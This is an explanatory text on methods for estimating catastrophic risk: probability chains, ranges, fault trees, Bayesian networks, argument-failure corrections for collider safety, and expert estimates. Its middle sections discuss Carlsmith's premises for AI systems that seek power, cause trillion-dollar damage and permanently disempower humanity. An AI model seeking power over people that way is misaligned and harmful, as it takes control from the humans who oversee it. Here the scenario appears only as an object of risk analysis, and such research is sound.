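To estimate the computing power needed for each level, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts in the model by the operations each part needs per time step and the number of steps per second. At level 5, the model has 10^15 compartments (small sections of neurons). Each needs 1,000 operations per step, at 10,000 steps a second, so the total is 10^22 operations a second. They then extrapolated two trends in processing power per dollar, which was growing tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

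| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million, ordinary computer trend | Earliest year for $1 million, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | The firing of individual neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also the electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
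| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

On an exponential trend, even large errors in the requirement change the date only slightly. The inputs that Sandberg and Bostrom list for level 4 (10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps) multiply to 10^19, ten times the total they printed, but correcting the total would delay the dates by only four to six years. The choices of trend and level matter much more. At level 5, the two trends give dates 35 years apart, and going from level 4 to level 6 adds 25 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 on the other.

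Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is enough. On the ordinary computer trend, this is true only for a project that spends $1 billion, which moves the date from 2068 to about 2049. These dates are only for hardware. The project would also have to scan a brain and work out how its parts behave, and neither task had a price trend as regular as the one for computers.

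In May 2023 thirty researchers met near Oxford, with Sandberg as co-chair, to discuss whether emulation could arrive soon enough to help with AI safety. They hoped that software minds copied from people would share human values. The talks summarised in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) suggest that it was still far from settled how much detail an emulation would need. The neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet argued that earlier speakers had overlooked glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and that nobody had good models of what they compute. Barry Bentley reported that in the worm *C. elegans*, only about 1% of neuron pairs with correlated activity are connected by a synapse. If signals outside the synapses matter that much, a wiring diagram will not be enough to emulate a brain.

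Estimates of the remaining time differed accordingly. Robert McIntyre, of the brain preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years, while a working group on glial cells expected a complete model to take fifty. Participants broadly agreed that the 2008 roadmap needed an update, which they planned to publish in 2024.

Computing power seems less of an obstacle now than it did in 2008. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe simulations with simplified neurons that approach the scale of a human brain. They think the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains are now memory and the speed of connections between processors. Lack of data is a more fundamental limit. Nobody has recorded every signal from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and nobody can reliably infer what a neuron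 does from its shape and connections.

Mapping those connections is also expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for the 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the automated tracing would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected limited processing power to hold emulation back, and they were right to expect that the funding needed for large scanning and image-processing facilities would too.

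### Chains of steps

A disaster that has never happened may still begin with events that have. Analysts can use this by breaking the disaster into a chain of steps and estimating each one separately:

P(disaster) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × ...

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They discuss a work by the cryptographer Martin Hellman, who used a chain of four events to estimate the probability that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 ends in nuclear war.

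To illustrate such a chain with invented numbers, suppose a dangerous confrontation between nuclear powers begins once every 20 years. One in three grows into a crisis on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis, one such crisis in five leads somebody to use a nuclear weapon, and one such use in four leads to all-out war. The yearly chance of all-out war is then 1/20 × 1/3 × 1/5 × 1/4, or 1 in 1,200. There is some historical evidence on how often confrontations begin and grow, but almost none on the last two steps. According to Beard and colleagues, Hellman openly selected his evidence to avoid looking alarmist, so his result isn't a neutral best guess.

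The best-known chain of probabilities for artificial intelligence comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion. To estimate the chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

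| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
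| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. For example, he put the fifth premise at only 40% because a disaster costing a trillion dollars, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, would still be far less severe than the end of human control. He expected such a disaster to provoke recalls, laws and perhaps international bans, but he wasn't confident that they would be enough.

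He also tested how much the result depended on his inputs. It fell to about 1% with low estimates for every premise and rose to about 40% with high ones. His own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

The 5% figure is therefore a poor measurement of the risk, but the chain of premises helps locate disagreements. Someone who now considers the first premise certain but keeps the rest of Carlsmith's original numbers should arrive at about 8%. If she instead puts the risk at 50%, most of her disagreement with him must be about the later premises. The premises can also be used to organize evidence, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) does with a closely related list of claims.

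### How chains go wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a factory has four safeguards, and each fails 30% of the time. An analyst who treats the failures as independent will calculate the chance that all four fail as 0.3^4, or about 0.8%.

But the 30% may be an average over two equally common kinds of factory. In well-run factories each safeguard fails 10% of the time, and in badly run ones 50%. All four then fail in 0.01% of cases at well-run factories and 6.25% at badly run ones, an average of 3.1%. The analyst's estimate would be too low by a factor of almost four, because a failed safeguard is a sign of bad management, which makes the others more likely to fail.

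Each of Carlsmith's premises is conditional on the earlier ones, so his method is valid in principle. However, he warned that people find it hard to imagine fully what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, the technical problem would probably be hard and the authorities would probably be responding badly. A forecaster who is still picturing today's world will give the next premise too low a probability.

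A related problem is that long chains of premises can produce estimates that are too low, because people hesitate to give any claim a very high probability. Ten steps at 90% each come to 35%, even if a well-informed forecaster would have put most of them at 99%. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this the multiple-stage fallacy. As a check, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Shortening an argument can also mislead, because a single vague premise can hide several steps that all have to happen.

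Chains also leave out other routes to the same disaster. Carlsmith pointed out that his 5% figure is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since the catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for instance, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also deliberately excluded catastrophes that don't centre on power-seeking, such as those in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so the 5% is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

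### One model, two answers

The most extreme disagreement that Beard and colleagues describe is over the chance that experiments on modified influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby made one estimate, and the virologist Ron Fouchier made another. Both estimates were based on the same simple model, in which a laboratory worker catches the virus and biosecurity measures then fail to contain it, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

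If two estimates are each the product of two inputs and differ by a factor of ten million, they must disagree on at least one input by a factor of more than 3,000. The dispute must therefore be about the inputs. Both kinds of failure have happened in laboratories before, but it is hard to decide which past cases are comparable. Fouchier argued that anyone who uses the historical record must allow for the general improvement in safety standards, which is reasonable because some of the recorded accidents happened under conditions that no longer exist.

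The record doesn't show how large that allowance should be. An analyst who counts only laboratories with the newest protections may find no infections at all. But even if the true rate were 2.3% a year, there would be a one in ten chance of seeing no infections in 100 laboratory-years. Such a record can't support a rate as low as one in a million, which has to be estimated by multiplying together judgements about how well each safeguard works. That estimate is only as good as the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. When the figure is that small, the chance that the whole argument is mistaken also matters.

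Beard and colleagues rate such simple models low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness to policymakers, but value them as a way to apply existing evidence with little effort and to stimulate further research. The influenza dispute supports both judgements. Either estimate alone would have badly misled a minister about how much anyone knew, but someone who saw both would know which inputs needed better data.

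### Ranges instead of single numbers

Part of the trouble is the habit of entering a single number for each step. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) showed how misleading this can be. The paradox is that astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, even though the galaxy has so many stars that some ought to exist even if each star has only a small chance of producing one.

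In their toy example, a star produces a civilisation only if nine conditions are met, and the probability of each could be anything between 0 and 0.2. The obvious method is to use the middle value, 0.1, for all nine, which gives each star a chance of 0.1^9, or one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilisations is then 100, and the probability of finding none is about 3.7 × 10^-44.

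Sandberg and colleagues then included the uncertainty in the calculation by using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer drew each of the nine probabilities at random from between 0 and 0.2, multiplied them, worked out whether the galaxy was empty, and repeated this many times. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of cases.

The average number of civilisations is still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls it up. The expected number is below about nine in half of the draws and below one in roughly a quarter, because several of the factors are small at the same time. The first calculation used only the middle values, so it excluded these cases and implied more certainty than anyone had.

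Sandberg and colleagues found the same effect in published estimates. Astronomers usually calculate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation stays detectable. The team randomly recombined the values that researchers had proposed for each factor. The median result was 100 civilisations, but 30% of the results were below one. Even someone who trusts this mostly optimistic literature should therefore think there is about a one in three chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

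This weakens the argument that a Great Filter may lie ahead of humanity, because an empty sky needs no special explanation if it isn't surprising. Sandberg and colleagues also thought that scientists know far less about how often life begins than about how long civilisations last. They put the first uncertainty at 200 orders of magnitude or more and the second at about eight, so the silence is much more likely to mean that life rarely begins than that civilisations die out early. The figure of 200 is a judgement, and a reader who is confident that life starts easily would still find the silence somewhat puzzling.

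For a single event with independent steps, multiplying the average probabilities gives the correct overall probability, so using ranges doesn't change the result. Using the average gives the wrong answer when the same unknown rate applies many times, as it does to billions of stars or to many years in a row. Suppose the yearly chance of some accident is equally likely to be 2% or 0.02%, which averages about 1%. At a fixed 1%, the chance of 200 years without an accident is 13%. Keeping both possibilities raises it to 49%, because the lower rate would almost certainly produce no accidents in that time.

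Analysts can also exaggerate their uncertainty. Beard and colleagues warn against multiplying all the lowest values together and then all the highest, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes. Carlsmith's span from 1% to 40% came from combining low and high inputs in this way. When he sampled from ranges instead, the span narrowed a little, but he noted that the sampling missed some of the correlations between his premises.

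### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Safety engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to show several ways the same accident could happen. The analyst writes the accident at the top and works backwards to its causes, joining them with "and" gates, where all the causes below must occur, and "or" gates, where any one of them is enough.

Another example, again with invented numbers, is a nuclear launch in response to a false alarm. The alarm can come from a faulty sensor or from a training exercise that somebody mistakes for an attack, each with a 5% chance per year. An "or" gate joins these two causes, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. For a launch, the staff must also fail to notice the error (1 in 10) and a leader must order a response (1 in 50). An "and" gate joins these to the alarm, so the chance of a launch is about 1 in 5,000 per year.

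The tree also shows that removing all sensor faults would roughly halve the risk. Halving the rate at which staff miss an error would have about the same effect and might be cheaper. Beard and colleagues found that researchers had applied fault trees to nuclear war and to AI safety.

A standard fault tree treats its basic causes as independent, so using one would repeat the mistake about the factory with four safeguards. A Bayesian network can avoid this. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. For the factory, a node for management quality would have arrows to all four safeguards.

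An analyst can then update the network after a near miss. If the first safeguard fails and nothing else is known about the factory, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the factory is badly run from 50% to 83%, and the chance that the other three safeguards would also fail is about 10%. An analyst who assumed independence would still put it at 0.3^3, or 2.7%. Every fault tree can be written as a Bayesian network, but Bayesian networks can also represent common causes and partial dependence.

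Beard and colleagues compared these methods on a four-point scale from very low to high.

| | Simple models, including chains | Fault trees | Bayesian networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Low | Medium | Medium to high |
| Handling of uncertainty | Low | Low | High |
| Ease of use for small research groups | High | Medium | Low |
| Usefulness for policy | Low | Medium | Medium |

Bayesian networks score low for ease of use because they need so many numbers. A node with five yes-or-no causes needs a table of 32 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Engineers can fill in such tables for a chemical plant from maintenance records, but most of the entries for an unprecedented catastrophe would be guesses. Beard and colleagues warn that the modeller's choice of priors can strongly affect the result when evidence is sparse. In 2020 they knew of no Bayesian network applied directly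 to existential risk, although researchers had used one for catastrophic floods in China.

Carlsmith's argument would be a natural candidate for such a network. The difficulty of controlling an AI system's goals affects at least his third, fourth and fifth premises, so it could have its own node with arrows to all three. This would account for the dependence between the premises that worried him. The modeller would still need a probability for each level of difficulty, and for each premise at each level, and she could get most of these only by asking people what they think.

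## When the argument is likelier to be wrong than the disaster is to happen

An analyst can easily arrive at a risk of one in a billion by multiplying enough small probabilities, but that figure is the chance of disaster assuming her argument is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that no argument can fully account for the chance that it is mistaken, and that this chance may be far larger than one in a billion.

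### From the reported risk to the actual risk

Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X given A), but someone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X):

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

The second term of the sum is the risk from argument failure, where the risk calculation rests on a faulty theory, a faulty model or an arithmetic error.

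Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, she thinks the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to her estimate of the risk. The possibility that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway adds slightly less than one in a billion, so her total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

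If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. Refining the original calculation would therefore barely help. A new result of one in a trillion would lower the reader's total by only 0.1%. A proof that the catastrophe is impossible wouldn't help much either, since it would reduce P(X given A) to zero but leave the risk from argument failure unchanged.

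The correction matters only when the reported risk is very small and the stakes are high. An extra 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but makes no practical difference to a risk of 10%. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, but the same increase in the chance of a house fire would not justify a study.

### Theory, model and calculation

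Risk analysts usually distinguish doubts about a model from doubts about the numbers they put into it. Ord and colleagues found this distinction too crude because it leaves out errors in the background theory and unnoticed slips, so they divided an argument into theory, model and calculation.

In an estimate of whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model applies that theory to the particular asteroid. It includes the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, and choices such as whether to ignore the pull of the other planets. The calculation turns the model into a probability. The theory and the model don't have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many problems but not for electrons in an atom.

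If T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C that the calculation is correct, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

The formula has a separate term for the calculation because the arithmetic can be right even if the assumptions behind it are wrong. It also lets a reviewer see which part of an argument is weakest. If, hypothetically, the theory and the calculation each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and the model had a 1 in 100 chance, the argument would have about a 1.2% chance of failing, mostly because of the model.

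Ord and colleagues use Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as their example of a failed theory. Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, which is too low by a factor of more than 100. They attribute the error to the omission of radioactive decay, a source of heat that physicists had not yet discovered. They would count the same omission today as a failure of the model, since a modern physicist would know the theory but fail to apply it.

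The Los Alamos designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but a bad model. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons on 1 March 1954 and got 15, because their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout spread over parts of the Marshall Islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high, so neither expertise nor awareness of the stakes guarantees that an argument is sound.

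NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error. Software from the contractor Lockheed Martin used imperial units, while the NASA software that received its output expected metric ones. According to a white paper that the Future of Humanity Institute produced with the insurer Amlin, at least two navigators had noticed discrepancies, but others dismissed their concerns.

### How often arguments fail

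Journals retract about 1 in 16,000 of the papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. Ord and colleagues cited a statistical estimate that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Unintentional errors, rather than misconduct, accounted for 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002. Since many serious errors never lead to a retraction, Ord and colleagues thought a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw was optimistic for a typical paper.

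Ord and colleagues used dosing errors in hospitals to estimate how often people get simple calculations wrong. In a typical study, about 5% of drug administrations involve an error, and 15–40% of these errors are wrong doses, so staff get the dose wrong roughly 1–2% of the time. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but the researchers doubted that analysts were many orders of magnitude better and considered 1 in 1,000 a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation.

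These comparisons are loose. Ord and colleagues acknowledged that physics may have a lower error rate than medicine. Many errors are also harmless, so the chance of an error that overturns the conclusion must be lower than the chance of any error. They cited a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results, but most of these came from rounding or copying, and a rounding error will rarely make a dangerous experiment look safe.

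Nuclear power offers a more direct check, because reactor accidents are common enough to count. According to the white paper, models put the chance of a meltdown at around one in a million per reactor per year. The industry had three major accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 2 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If the modelled figure were right, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would be less than one in a million. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the white paper took the modelled figure from a report on advanced designs and the accidents happened at older plants. Even so, a 200-fold gap suggests that the models left out much of the risk at real plants.

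### The strangelet calculation

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, which smash beams of particles together at close to the speed of light. In 1999, physicists were about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One worry was that it would create strange matter. Ordinary matter contains up and down quarks, while strange matter would also contain a third type. If strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, a small negatively charged lump of it, called a strangelet, might attract atomic nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth was strange matter.

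Physicists usually answer such fears with the cosmic ray argument. Particles from space constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon has survived. However, a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and would be less likely to interact with anything. A head-on collision between two beams could leave a much slower one.

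In 1999, Dar, De Rujula and colleagues tried to close this gap. They estimated how many strangelets would form when cosmic rays collide in open space. Galactic magnetic fields would slow these strangelets down, and newly forming stars would absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would destroy these stars, so the rate at which astronomers see stars explode limits how many dangerous strangelets there can be. They put the risk at less than 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

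This argument needs about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. Even if the argument is wrong, the disaster may well not happen. But for possible errors to add less than 2 in a billion to the risk, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million. A physicist might believe it is that low, but would need reasons from outside the 30 steps.

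Kent pointed out mistakes in how different versions of the paper stated its probabilities. Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom objected that the safety case ignored observation selection effects, and published a corrected bound of less than one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues call this omission a demonstrated flaw in an important risk argument. If Thomas is right that our survival does count as evidence, it may not have been a flaw. Years after RHIC started, experts still disagree about whether a key step in its safety case was valid.

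### Black holes at the LHC

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN started near Geneva in 2008, would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) describes how the case for the collider's safety kept changing. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody had observed. The following year, a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation questioned Hawking radiation, and CERN commissioned a new study.

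The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published that study in 2008. Ord and colleagues praised it as a good way to deal with argument failure because it has three layers of argument, each of which matters only if the previous ones are wrong.

1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay almost at once.
2. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep their electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would get stuck inside the Earth, just like those from a collider, so the Earth's survival would show that both are harmless.
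3. If they neither decayed nor stayed charged, there would be two possibilities. Some would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first. Any that grew quickly would also have eaten white dwarfs and neutron stars, which astronomers observe to be far older than that would allow.

If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail together only one time in a million. Real arguments are rarely that independent. The white paper describes an attempt to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking the majority result. Separate programmers made similar mistakes in the same places, so the method worked less well than its inventors had hoped. In the black hole study, the third layer uses observations of stars, so it would not fail just because Hawking was wrong. But the same two physicists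 wrote all three layers and could have shared a blind spot.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" but gave no probability. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed their conclusion, and according to Johnson, they answered some but not all of his arguments.

Ord and colleagues then asked how reliable the safety argument would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. The destruction of the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, the world population at the time. If society is willing to accept at most L expected deaths, then

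6.5 billion × P(X given not-A) × P(not-A) ≤ L

To keep expected deaths to 1,000 or fewer, the chance that CERN's safety argument contains a serious error, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does, must not exceed about 1 in 6.5 million. Ord and colleagues granted, for the sake of argument, that only 1 in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's would contain a serious error. The chance of disaster given such an error would then have to be below 0.15%. With a more typical error rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have to be below 0.015%. They thought it overly bold to assume such low values without a substantive argument, even without counting the loss of all future generations.

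"Probing the Improbable" did not conclude that the LHC was dangerous. It called for a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics to estimate the missing probabilities, but predicted that CERN would go ahead without one. A defender of the collider could have made a rough estimate using Laplace's rule. If 1,000 earlier experiments had created new physical conditions without disaster, the rule would put the chance of disaster in the next one at about 0.1%, just under the 0.15% limit. But the figure of 1,000 is invented, and the defender would have to show that those experiments were comparable.

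The LHC has since operated without causing a disaster. This is weak evidence about who was right, because nobody in the dispute needed to believe that disaster was likely. We would almost certainly have survived whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

Johnson also describes a 2007 test in which one of the LHC's magnet units exploded because of a design defect. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, said his staff were "dumbfounded" to have missed a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews had also missed it. Designing a magnet is different from proving that black holes are harmless, but the episode shows that competent people can miss an elementary mistake even after repeated reviews.

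### Objections to the method

A flaw in the argument could mean that the risk is either higher or lower than reported, as Ord and colleagues acknowledged. But if the reported risk is one in a billion, allowing for error lowers the estimate only if the probability of disaster given a flawed argument is also below one in a billion, and almost any value a reader might choose is higher. If a disaster is reported as nearly certain, allowing for error should lower the estimate.

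A second worry is that the method forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. This reply works for pencils, but for a new technology the answer depends on which mechanisms count as plausible, and the formula can't be used to determine that. The problem also resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss determines a decision.

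The most damaging objection is that the probabilities in the correction are guesses. Ord and colleagues admitted accurate values are almost impossible to get, but said even crude ones change how we should look at a risk. The table shows how the total probability of disaster depends on these guesses when the reported risk is one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total risk if a flaw means a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster | Total risk if it means 1 in 1 million | Total risk if it means 1 in 1 billion |
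|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The total varies by a factor of 10,000, and most of the variation comes from the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, for which there is the least evidence. Retraction rates don't help here, because they are only evidence of how often arguments fail. The one in a million in the original example is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of any real risk. The method does show that a single calculation can't justify a figure of one in a billion. Anyone defending that figure must also explain why disaster would be very unlikely even if the calculation were wrong.

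The authors also considered that their own paper might be mistaken. If there is a 90% chance that readers should take reported risks at face value, and a 10% chance that one in a billion should become one in a million, the overall estimate is

0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000,000

or about one in 10 million. This is still a hundred times the reported figure. Even readers who think the paper is probably wrong should therefore make a large correction, provided they accept one in a million as the alternative.

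Johnson goes further than Ord and colleagues and considers a very low calculated probability of disaster virtually meaningless, because the chance of error is so much larger. He proposes that courts judge risky experiments by qualitative reasoning. Ord and colleagues thought that people could still use low probabilities, and repeated Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery if we could never correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. A lottery is an unusually easy case, since its organisers design the mechanism themselves and can watch millions of tickets lose, but it does show that a very small probability can be correct.

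### Checking only the unwelcome results

Ord and colleagues warned that people who want a particular answer tend to build models that produce it, whether they are advocates hoping to show safety or protesters hoping to show danger. FHI later studied a related problem for Amlin. Many insurers use the same few catastrophe models, and the company wanted to know whether this could create the kind of shared vulnerability that contributed to the financial crisis of 2007–8. Sandberg records that Amlin paid the institute £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016.

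One result was *Biased error search as a risk of modelling in insurance* (Beckstead, Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). Snyder-Beattie, who managed the project, explained the idea to a trade news site in *Amlin and Oxford Uni probe modelling risk*. He said market forces or personal incentives may influence when people search a model for errors, what kinds they look for and when they stop.

Checking unwelcome estimates more carefully than welcome ones can bias the results even if every correction is right. Suppose twenty teams estimate the same risk and each makes one mistake of the same size. Ten of the mistakes make the risk look too high and ten make it look too low. The client would like the risk to be low, so reviewers check the high estimates carefully and fix nine of them, but they only glance at the low ones and fix one. Nine of the ten remaining mistakes understate the risk. The errors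 cancelled out before the review, but now the average is too low.

The white paper illustrates this with a story from the physicist Richard Feynman. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using falling drops of oil, but his value was slightly low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later measurements crept upwards instead of jumping to the right value. Feynman explained that physicists looked harder for reasons their result might be wrong when it was well above Millikan's than when it was close to his.

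A similar thing happened at JP Morgan, where a spreadsheet error halved a measure of volatility, making potential losses look smaller. The bank's investment office had been under great pressure to bring that figure down, and the error contributed to billion-dollar losses. This fits the theory, though a single case can't show how often an unwelcome error of the same size would have been caught sooner.

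The white paper says the trade-offs could be substantial but that no quantitative information exists on their size. Thirty academics and industry practitioners contributed to it, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). Its scorecard of modelling risks, with weights based on expert opinion, simulations and a pilot experiment, gives lopsided error checking 7 points out of 100, against 14 for a lack of diversity among models.

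Their remedy is to check a random sample of results, including those that look normal. On the scorecard, a company scores highest if it carefully checks at least 10% of its apparently normal decisions, and lowest if it checks fewer than 0.1%. For catastrophic risks, Ord and colleagues recommended having other people repeat the calculations independently, and setting up a "red team" to argue that the danger is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively. They also suggested testing a model on smaller, more common accidents of the same type, where researchers can compare its predictions with events. They thought these methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

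It can be hard to find an independent red team. Johnson notes that about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN, and that all five members of the group that reviewed the LHC's safety came from CERN's own theory division. One of them, Mangano, had co-written the study the group's report relied on. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion". He may well have been right about the physics, but reviewers who are sure of the answer have little reason to look for mistakes in the arguments for it.

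Experience may not make reviewers better at this. In *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2015), Sandberg observed that people don't learn which behaviour is correct when feedback is slow or absent. Someone with a long and successful career predicting rare disasters may simply have been lucky that none occurred.

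## Individual estimates and surveys of experts

Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources they reviewed, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Some of these opinions come from one author, and others are averages of questionnaire responses.

### Single authors

The philosopher John Leslie wrote in *The End of the World* (1996) that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries might be as high as 70%, a risk of at least 30%. Leslie was a leading defender of the doomsday argument and used it to set his prior. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. Beard and colleagues class his figure as an opinion given without clear reasoning and intended as a scientist's warning.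 They think Bostrom reached his figure of at least 25% by taking a prior based on analytical arguments and adjusting it to fit what he called the balance of evidence.

Aird (2020) collected dozens of such estimates in a public spreadsheet and converted those of total risk to risk per century, assuming a constant yearly risk. Leslie's 30% over five centuries becomes 1 − 0.7^(1/5), or 6.9% per century, and Rees's figure becomes 51%. The eight estimates that Aird could convert average 18.2%.

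That average is close to the best-known recent figure, Ord's 1 in 6, but the eight numbers range from about 1% to 51% and refer to different outcomes. Rees was writing about civilisation, Leslie about extinction, and another author about "global catastrophic risk". At least three of the eight draw on the doomsday argument, so anyone who rejects that argument should discard them. Aird also warned that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures. He left out an often-quoted number from the Stern Review of the economics of climate change because it was never meant as an estimate.

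### Ord's table

Ord published his figures in *The Precipice* (2020). They are for existential catastrophes in the hundred years from 2020.

| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
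| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" means the system pursues goals its makers did not intend. If the rows were independent, they would combine to about 18%, close to Ord's total. Without the AI row, they would combine to about 9%, so Ord's judgement about AI accounts for roughly half the total.

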